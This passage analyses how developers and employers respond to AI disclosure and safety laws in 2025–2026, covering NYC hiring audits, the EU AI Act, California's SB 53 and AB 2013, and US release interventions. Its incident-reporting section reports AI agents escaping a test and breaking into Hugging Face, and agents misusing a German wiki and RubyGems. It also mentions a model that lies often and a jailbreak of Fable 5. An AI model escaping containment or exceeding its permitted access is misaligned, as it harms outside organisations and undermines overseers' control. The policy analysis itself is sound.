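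An employer that has paid for an audit but not published it knows about the law and is able to comply. It may have calculated that publishing the audit would help somebody sue for discrimination. A single continuing violation of Local Law 144 would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. A developer might make a similar calculation when deciding whether to disclose its training data.

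A longer search found more audits but did not solve the problem of null compliance. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every report published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Their results included about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software may not rank or reject anyone in a way that the law covers, so the gap between the two figures does not measure non-compliance either.

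The published audits also had serious weaknesses. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that the missing data could often conceal an impact ratio below 0.8. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the public record, and the city kept no central collection.

### What the city's enforcement missed

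The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, had legal powers that the researchers lacked, but it did not learn much more. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Both reviews covered only companies that had posted audits, so they missed employers that had ignored the law altogether.

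The complaint system was unreliable too. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The agency had earlier testified that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". Because most of the test calls never reached the agency, the lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants who do not know that a tool has scored them are also unlikely to complain about it.

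Education can improve compliance among complacent employers, as reminders did among forgetful German parents. German officials knew which families to remind, but DCWP had no list of employers that used a covered tool.

The law remains in force, and enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists Local Law 144 among the laws that DCWP enforces. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help it build cases. In October, DCWP also proposed a rule that would bar companies from escaping liability under consumer law by blaming the technology they used. Its $131.5 million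 settlement with DoorDash in September shows it is willing to seek large sums, although that case concerned delivery workers' pay.

This change could help explain why employers had published so few audits. If many more audits appeared soon after DCWP began to ask for demonstrations, some of the employers that had published none must have been covered by the law and able to comply. If few appeared, more of those employers were probably exempt or had stopped using their tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

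### Ignorance, incapacity, exemption and refusal

There is little survey evidence on why developers and employers do not comply. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a 58-question survey of 15 participants about the AI Act and related work. Five described their knowledge of the Act as basic, and seven spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory compliance. They expected the work to increase substantially once the whole Act applied. With 15 participants, a single answer changes a result by almost seven percentage points. The figures also do not compare small firms with large ones, so they cannot show whether small developers know less about the law or pay more, relative to their size, to follow it.

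There is still good reason to expect that small developers will lack the capacity to comply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* reports that small firms and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act. Some now have help from online tools that ask a developer questions and work out which duties apply. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) explains that the Act also gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop a system under an authority's supervision, as well as training and dedicated channels for questions. The Commission has opened a service desk and offers its own compliance checker.

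Authorities could also use that help, like the offer of a free evaluation, to learn why a developer has not complied. They could record which developers asked for help and whether those developers later published the required documents. If a developer had a template and an answer from the service desk but still could not produce the documents, it would probably lack money or technical skill, not legal knowledge.

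Exemption is harder to verify because developers and employers first decide for themselves whether they are exempt, and usually tell nobody. A short mandatory declaration would help. New York City could require every employer that uses hiring software to name the product and, if it considers itself exempt, say why. DCWP could then compare employers that use the same product and question those whose reasons seemed weak. A declaration would take a large company little effort, but requiring one from everyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face would burden hundreds of thousands of hobbyists for little benefit. For uploaded models, it would make more sense to require declarations only from the owners of widely used general-purpose models.

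There is almost no open refusal in this evidence. None of the employers that answered Wright and colleagues is on record as rejecting the law on principle, and the nine Hugging Face cards that disputed the Act's reach cited grounds such as its definitions or the lack of a certifying authority. Committed refusers may be rare among small developers and employers, or they may have no reason to identify themselves. Claiming an exemption is safer than announcing a refusal and works equally well as long as no official examines the tool or the model.

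## How individual companies responded to disclosure laws

Small developers have little reason to announce that they refuse to comply with disclosure rules, but some of the largest developers have publicly objected to the rules, and others have had to defend how they interpret them. Four cases since July 2025 are documented well enough in statements, court papers and official replies to compare what each company did with the reasons it gave.

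A single case can prove that a response is possible, for example that a rich company will sue a state rather than quietly risk a small penalty. It cannot show how common the response is or that a law caused it, since nobody can observe the same company in the same months without the law. A company's stated reasons are limited evidence of its motives, because a company that objects on principle would publish much the same statement as one bargaining for a softer rule.

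### Meta and the Code of Practice

On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) notes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the company had already criticised the European Commission's work on these models, claiming that it stifled innovation. Meta had published a safety framework in February 2025 under the Seoul commitments, though experts later graded it poorly.

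Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the decision in a LinkedIn post that the financial news site TipRanks reproduced. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus, that asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

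Meta can legally decline to sign, but the Act's general duties still apply to it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) makes clear that these duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model, so Meta must still persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

Kaplan's statement has most of the signs of committed non-compliance, since Meta explained its refusal publicly before any deadline had passed. But Meta refused only the optional Code, not the Act, and bargaining would explain the refusal equally well. Meta announced it during a campaign to delay the rules, and the company's size strengthened that campaign. If Meta hoped to postpone its own duties, it failed, because the EU later delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

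Meta's lawyers may also have advised against signing out of caution. Signing commits a company to the Code's specific deadlines and procedures, when it could otherwise argue about what the Act itself requires. Kaplan's complaint about measures beyond the Act's scope would fit that advice.

After declining to sign the Code, Meta wrote a longer framework and ran more tests, which fits legal caution somewhat better than refusal on principle. The evidence is thin, however, because the documents that would show whether Meta complies with the Act go mainly to the AI Office. If Meta withheld those documents or fought the Office over them, that would be much stronger evidence of a principled objection than its decision not to sign.

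### xAI and California's training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Code's chapter on safety and security but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. Its own safety documents came late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies. By this account, xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline in the Seoul commitments.

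The August version of xAI's framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not fine xAI under it. The state could fine xAI for a similar release today if the company's framework still contained the limit.

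California's AB 2013 concerns training data, not catastrophic risk. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative system they have made available since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of information that the summary must cover. The governor signed the law in September 2024 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, so developers had fifteen months to prepare.

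xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. On 30 December, it published the new safety framework that SB 53 required from the same date. Within two days, the company had therefore challenged one Californian disclosure law and prepared to comply with another.

Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The complaint also argued that training datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. According to the privacy association IAPP, xAI argued under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution that the law violated its right to free speech, was too vague, and made it share valuable data without compensation.

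In January, xAI asked the federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough, because a company must show that it is likely to win to get such an order. The judge also criticised xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

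In March, a court declined to suspend AB 2013, California's AI data disclosure law, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI had sought the suspension, and the state's lawyers had opposed it. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the California Department of Justice welcomed the "key win" and promised to continue defending the law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

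On training data, xAI looks more committed to non-compliance than Meta does. It declined the Code's transparency and copyright chapters in Europe, then sued over a similar duty in California. A general dislike of regulation would not explain this, because xAI accepted safety rules in both places. But the lawsuit does not show that xAI broke the California law, since a company can publish the required summary while challenging the law.

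xAI presumably sued over more than the state's small penalty, since staying silent or posting a vague paragraph would probably have cost less than constitutional litigation. It may object on principle to the state forcing it to speak, or it may fear that rivals and copyright owners would use a summary against it. It may also want to discourage other states from copying the law.

California could learn more about xAI's motive for suing by offering to accept a confidential summary. A company worried about rivals should find that offer attractive, while one that thinks the state has no right to demand the information at all would keep litigating. A company that sued out of legal caution, because it found the duty too vague, would publish a short, general description and drop the case if the court ruled that this was enough.

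### OpenAI and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which predates the law. The framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are, and a "High" rating triggers extra safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described this as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was applying the rating as a precaution.

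Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out the argument. The framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

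OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It interprets its framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

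OpenAI and The Midas Project disagree about what OpenAI's framework requires and how autonomous the model is. If a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework however little autonomy the model has. If autonomy is also necessary, the case depends on how autonomous the model is, which OpenAI says it cannot yet measure definitively, so it uses substitute tests. The Midas Project objects that such tests cannot rule out autonomy, especially since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

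Several outsiders agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher adds that two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same conclusion, and that OpenAI admits on a later page of the system card that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. These commentators' opinions have no legal force, and each was already a critic or close observer of the company, but OpenAI's admission of ambiguity makes its position weaker than a flat denial would have.

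OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by changing one sentence before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. This would have cost very little, so expense does not explain why OpenAI didn't do it. Perhaps, out of complacency, nobody compared the old wording with the new rating in time. Or the company may not have wanted to announce that it was narrowing a safety promise the same week it released its most dangerous coding model.

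A calculating company would also have behaved this way if the safeguards were slow to build and a delay would have cost more than California's maximum fine. The pressure can also be subtler. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that the old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant ...", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But OpenAI's finding that its model lacked autonomy is the kind of judgement that such pressure would influence.

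Honest disagreement over what the framework means fits the public facts about as well as any of these explanations. OpenAI had just rated the model High without being sure it deserved that rating, which a company determined to avoid safeguards would be unlikely to do. Internal messages sent before the release about the wording could settle the question, but only an investigator could demand them.

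A representative of California's attorney general told Fortune that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny potential or ongoing investigations. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could help OpenAI defend what it wrote in the system card, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

A similar dispute arose in July 2026 over a different model and a higher rating. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" criteria for cybersecurity, which would require safeguards before development could continue. Two disputes in six months suggest that the rules a developer writes for itself will often be unclear when following them becomes burdensome.

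A fine against OpenAI would make other developers take their frameworks more seriously, but it might also lead them to promise less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already promised less by writing a separate, thin compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its more detailed policy voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the SB 53 framework would probably find that it complied.

### OpenAI's incident reports to the AI Office

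Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in full, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Before 2026, OpenAI had disclosed little about its procedure for reporting serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any such framework at the company. OpenAI had agreed with Anthropic, Google and Meta to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but that agreement covered exchanges within the industry.

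The first known test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. On 23 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission and praised the "good collaboration", according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

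OpenAI complied with its duty to report at least ten days before the Commission gained the power to fine it, so it faced no immediate penalty, although fines would soon be possible. It also had reasons to report besides the law. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, and OpenAI was about to name itself in public, so it would have been unwise to let European officials learn of the breach from the news.

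After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The two companies reported within weeks of each other, which makes this response look less peculiar to OpenAI, though Anthropic had just seen its rival do the same.

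OpenAI reported two earlier incidents less promptly or less completely. In one, its agents used a German wiki for developers as a message board for about two months. In the other, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

| Incident | How it became public | Report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI then identified its models | Yes, confirmed on 23 July |
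| German wiki, May to July 2026 | Outside researchers investigated; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, confirmed by 7 September; filing date not disclosed |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside researchers published an account in September | No formal report by 18 September |

The sources conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that it did not. But ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes Regnier confirming, eleven days earlier, that the Commission had received an incident report and was examining it. His on-the-record statement is the better evidence, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI delayed, because he would not say when the report had arrived.

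A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI's account is correct, it may have had nothing serious to report.

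Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. The company would have some basis for this. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody stole anything from the wiki and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour.

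OpenAI's disclosure may also have been delayed partly because its monitoring missed the wiki activity, which outside researchers later found. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants developers to keep records continuously because evidence of what led to an incident is easily lost. The monitoring gap does not explain the whole delay, however, since Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything.

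In mid-September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The framework could become substantive compliance if it changes what staff do when they notice strange behaviour. The announcement followed weeks of press coverage, a public warning from the Commission that reports were "not just a tick-box", and the start of the Commission's power to impose fines, all since the end of July. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most.

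There is also some doubt whether the AI Act covered the July breach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Regnier says the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones.

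California's reporting duty is clearer and much narrower. Nobody has reported any death, injury or catastrophic harm from the Hugging Face breach, so it could count as a critical incident only under the provision on models that deceive their developer. It is unclear whether exploiting a flaw in a test environment qualifies. OpenAI could therefore have had to report the breach in Europe but not in California. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the company filed a report in California anyway, because the state keeps these reports out of its public records.

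### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. The office used the first of those powers, the request for information, within weeks of receiving them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests by 26 August.

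Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that these requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient.

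Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that, as of mid-October, the Commission had only asked the two companies for information and had neither found a breach of the Act nor imposed a sanction. Enforcement in California is harder to follow because the attorney general's office will not confirm or deny investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has dropped a complaint or is still examining it.

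A request for information puts more pressure on a company than a reminder does, because the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer. It keeps complacent companies from overlooking the duty and calculating ones from counting on silence. Regnier told The New Indian Express that the rules had already forced developers to give regulators information, but he declined to give details (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Other developers therefore learn little about which practices the Office considers inadequate. American paper mills responded when a regulator fined neighbouring mills, but not when it sent those mills formal orders.

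The Office may struggle to go further. It has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, says is far too few. The Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could help considerably with incident reporting, since outsiders uncovered two of OpenAI's three incidents.

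The Office could also make future failures to report easier to interpret by publishing how it defines "serious incident". At present, a developer that does not report an escape that caused no measurable damage may be hiding it or may sincerely believe that it has no duty to report it. If the Office ruled that such escapes count, the second explanation would no longer be plausible. California could similarly explain how it interprets ambiguous promises in safety frameworks, even if it decided not to fine OpenAI.

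## Requirements that can stop a release

A developer can keep selling its models while the AI Office reads its answers to a request for information. Under an approval requirement, it earns nothing from a new model until an authority allows its release. Approval is therefore about the hardest kind of mandate to ignore, because a developer that does not comply loses the whole market, whereas it can budget for a penalty such as California's $1 million fine.

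China has made approval a routine step before release. The United States has no law requiring approval, but within two weeks in June 2026 its government forced two models off the market and restricted the launch of a third.

### What China's process asks for

China requires public generative AI services to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. One of its national standards sets out basic security requirements for these services. According to the Future of Life Institute, the standard covers training data safety, model safety and how to carry out a safety assessment, but does not mention frontier risks. DeepSeek helped to draft this standard, and Alibaba helped to draft a separate one on labelling AI-generated content.

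Unlike the labelling standard, which is binding, the security standard is voluntary. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a company that needs an official's approval has good reason to follow any standard the official is likely to consult.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have staff who know safety requirements well enough to help write them, yet both companies received failing or nearly failing grades for their frameworks on severe risks. This suggests that developers do what a mandate specifies and little else. Microsoft fits this pattern, since it began reviewing its framework less often once the EU's Code required at least one review every twelve months.

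Other explanations are possible. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests for severe risks and tells only its government would score badly. A company may also be good at checking training data and still have nobody who can judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen. China could distinguish between these explanations by adding a biological weapons test to the assessment. If the same developers passed it within months, that would show they already had the ability and nobody had required them to use it.

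Even a complete record of China's assessments would not be enough to measure how approval affects protection against catastrophe, because the process applies to public services generally and there is no similar group of Chinese services without it to compare. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones would mix the effect of approval with the effects of differences in money, chips, customers and politics.

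### A voluntary review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

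Under the order, a developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered. The developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and may help choose those partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release and states that the section creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

That disclaimer came out of a dispute in which some critics feared that a voluntary review would become licensing. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. The president signed twelve days later, after officials had cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

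Early access also predated the order. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its predecessor had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to evaluate their models before and after release. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Leading developers were therefore already doing much of what the order invited them to do, and little of it would count as additional compliance.

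### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

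The government acted after Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

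Officials gave a different account. According to the Atlantic Council article, one told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort" and that the government had first spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was and how the company behaved, and the evidence that could settle either question is not public.

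Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after withdrawing it. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

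Some of these terms may have changed little about what Anthropic did. Before the launch, it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. It had also begun to keep customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The promises to coordinate on future models and report malicious activity are more likely to go beyond what the company already did, but the two sides negotiated them in private, and outsiders cannot make the comparison.

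Nineteen days without the two models put far more financial pressure on Anthropic than any fine California could impose. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, their absence cost about $245 million, minus whatever customers spent on Anthropic's other models instead.

### OpenAI's restricted launch

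Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, about 20 companies got access, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, describes them more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

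OpenAI disliked the arrangement and wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

This is unusually good evidence that pressure changed a developer's behaviour, because the company said what it would otherwise have done. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one. The pressure therefore probably caused the restriction and most of the twelve-day wait.

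OpenAI's cooperation before the launch was probably not a response to the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, starting before that action. It had also welcomed the executive order within days of the signing.

The restricted launch did not necessarily make GPT-5.6 safer. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview, which gave it a chance to fix problems before millions of people had access. But it did not publish what it changed during those twelve days, or which of those changes it would not have made in an open launch.

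### Licensing or cooperation

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards these events as the start of a "de facto" licensing system. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may use it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that might decline to take part. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare in October, he asks which models the system covers and who may read its rules.

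Conner is a critic of the administration, but analysts with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The administration describes its scheme as voluntary cooperation and can point to the disclaimer in the order. It also has a legal reason to avoid the word "licence". As an article in Just Security explains, a mandatory permit scheme would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the executive order invoked neither. The export controls were a separate action under existing powers.

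Conner's description is more accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI in June, since neither could sell its new model freely until officials agreed. It is less clear whether a lasting system exists, because a licensing law normally specifies what applicants must prove, and the administration has kept its criteria secret. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on the finished framework in August and said they would not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to release key documents even after reaching an agreement in a freedom-of-information case.

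Official policy has also moved in the other direction. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, which the president called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, a team to check them and outside audits among the promises. None of these would let the government stop a release.

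### How an implied threat works

The salience of a voluntary scheme depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. On paper, the June order places no burden on a developer that ignores it. After 12 June, every American developer knew that the government could remove a model within hours and had been willing to do it. In the deterrence model's terms, companies' estimates of *p* probably rose even though the order's text had not changed, much as the paper mills' estimates did after a neighbour was fined. But OpenAI is only one company, and it might have accepted the White House's request even if it had not seen what happened to Anthropic.

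Reddy points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer willing to bet against escalation could decline to take part. No leading American developer is known to have tried. OpenAI objected but complied, like the "coerced acceptors" among the Western Australians with health conditions. It was therefore not a committed refuser in this case, at least given the consequences it expected for refusing.

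Tillipman argues that federal purchasing can make a voluntary review compulsory without any new law. An agency could give extra credit to bidders whose models have gone through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. The requirement could also reach developers that sell nothing to the government, because contractors would pass it on to their suppliers.

Losing federal business would have little direct effect on the largest developers. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, less than half a percent of its annualized revenue in May. Losing contractors as customers might hurt more, but probably less than losing the whole market. Purchasing rules should therefore influence companies that depend on government work more than those that sell mainly to the public.

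Everyone in the industry saw the penalty, but the rules are secret and only the companies in the August briefing know them. Semafor reports concern that other firms may not opt in because they know too little about the framework. Complacent developers outside that group get no reminder to respond to, and constrained ones can't ask for help with a test they haven't heard of.

The threat may also have encouraged companies to cooperate more with the government without making their models any safer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the shutdown followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of its models, so it was hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or hostility to the company. A rival could reasonably conclude that good relations with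 the White House protect a release better than further testing does.

The American interventions also don't show how approval itself affects safety. They affected two companies, under different legal arrangements and during a political dispute. No comparable developer was free of the threat during the same weeks, and the government published no test results from before and after the interventions. Its testing centre has since stopped publishing assessments, according to Associated Press reporting in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

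### The case for audits before release

An approval law could be more predictable than this. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would have to let independent auditors test it and examine the company's own results. The auditors would compare their findings with a published standard, and an authority could block the release if the model fell short. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on development and deployment.

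The main argument for such a law is that it reaches developers that voluntary schemes miss. According to an article in Just Security, the June order's weakness is that it cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". A law would also benefit developers that are willing to comply if their rivals must, since no competitor in the same market could gain by skipping the audit. And some harm cannot be undone later. For example, once a company has published a model's weights, neither a fine nor a recall order will retrieve the copies.

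Anthropic supports part of this idea, even though it lost its models. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The six signatories of the White House accord are about to try a weaker version. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. If they all do, it will show that large developers can arrange audits quickly, but much less about whether they would delay a model after a bad result, because the accord does not give the auditor the power to delay a release.

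There are no reliable tests for many of the most serious dangers. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. OpenAI concedes that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way someone might use a model.

An audit that can stop a release can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and that an audit catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 14 of the 100 models on average, of which only four or five would be dangerous.

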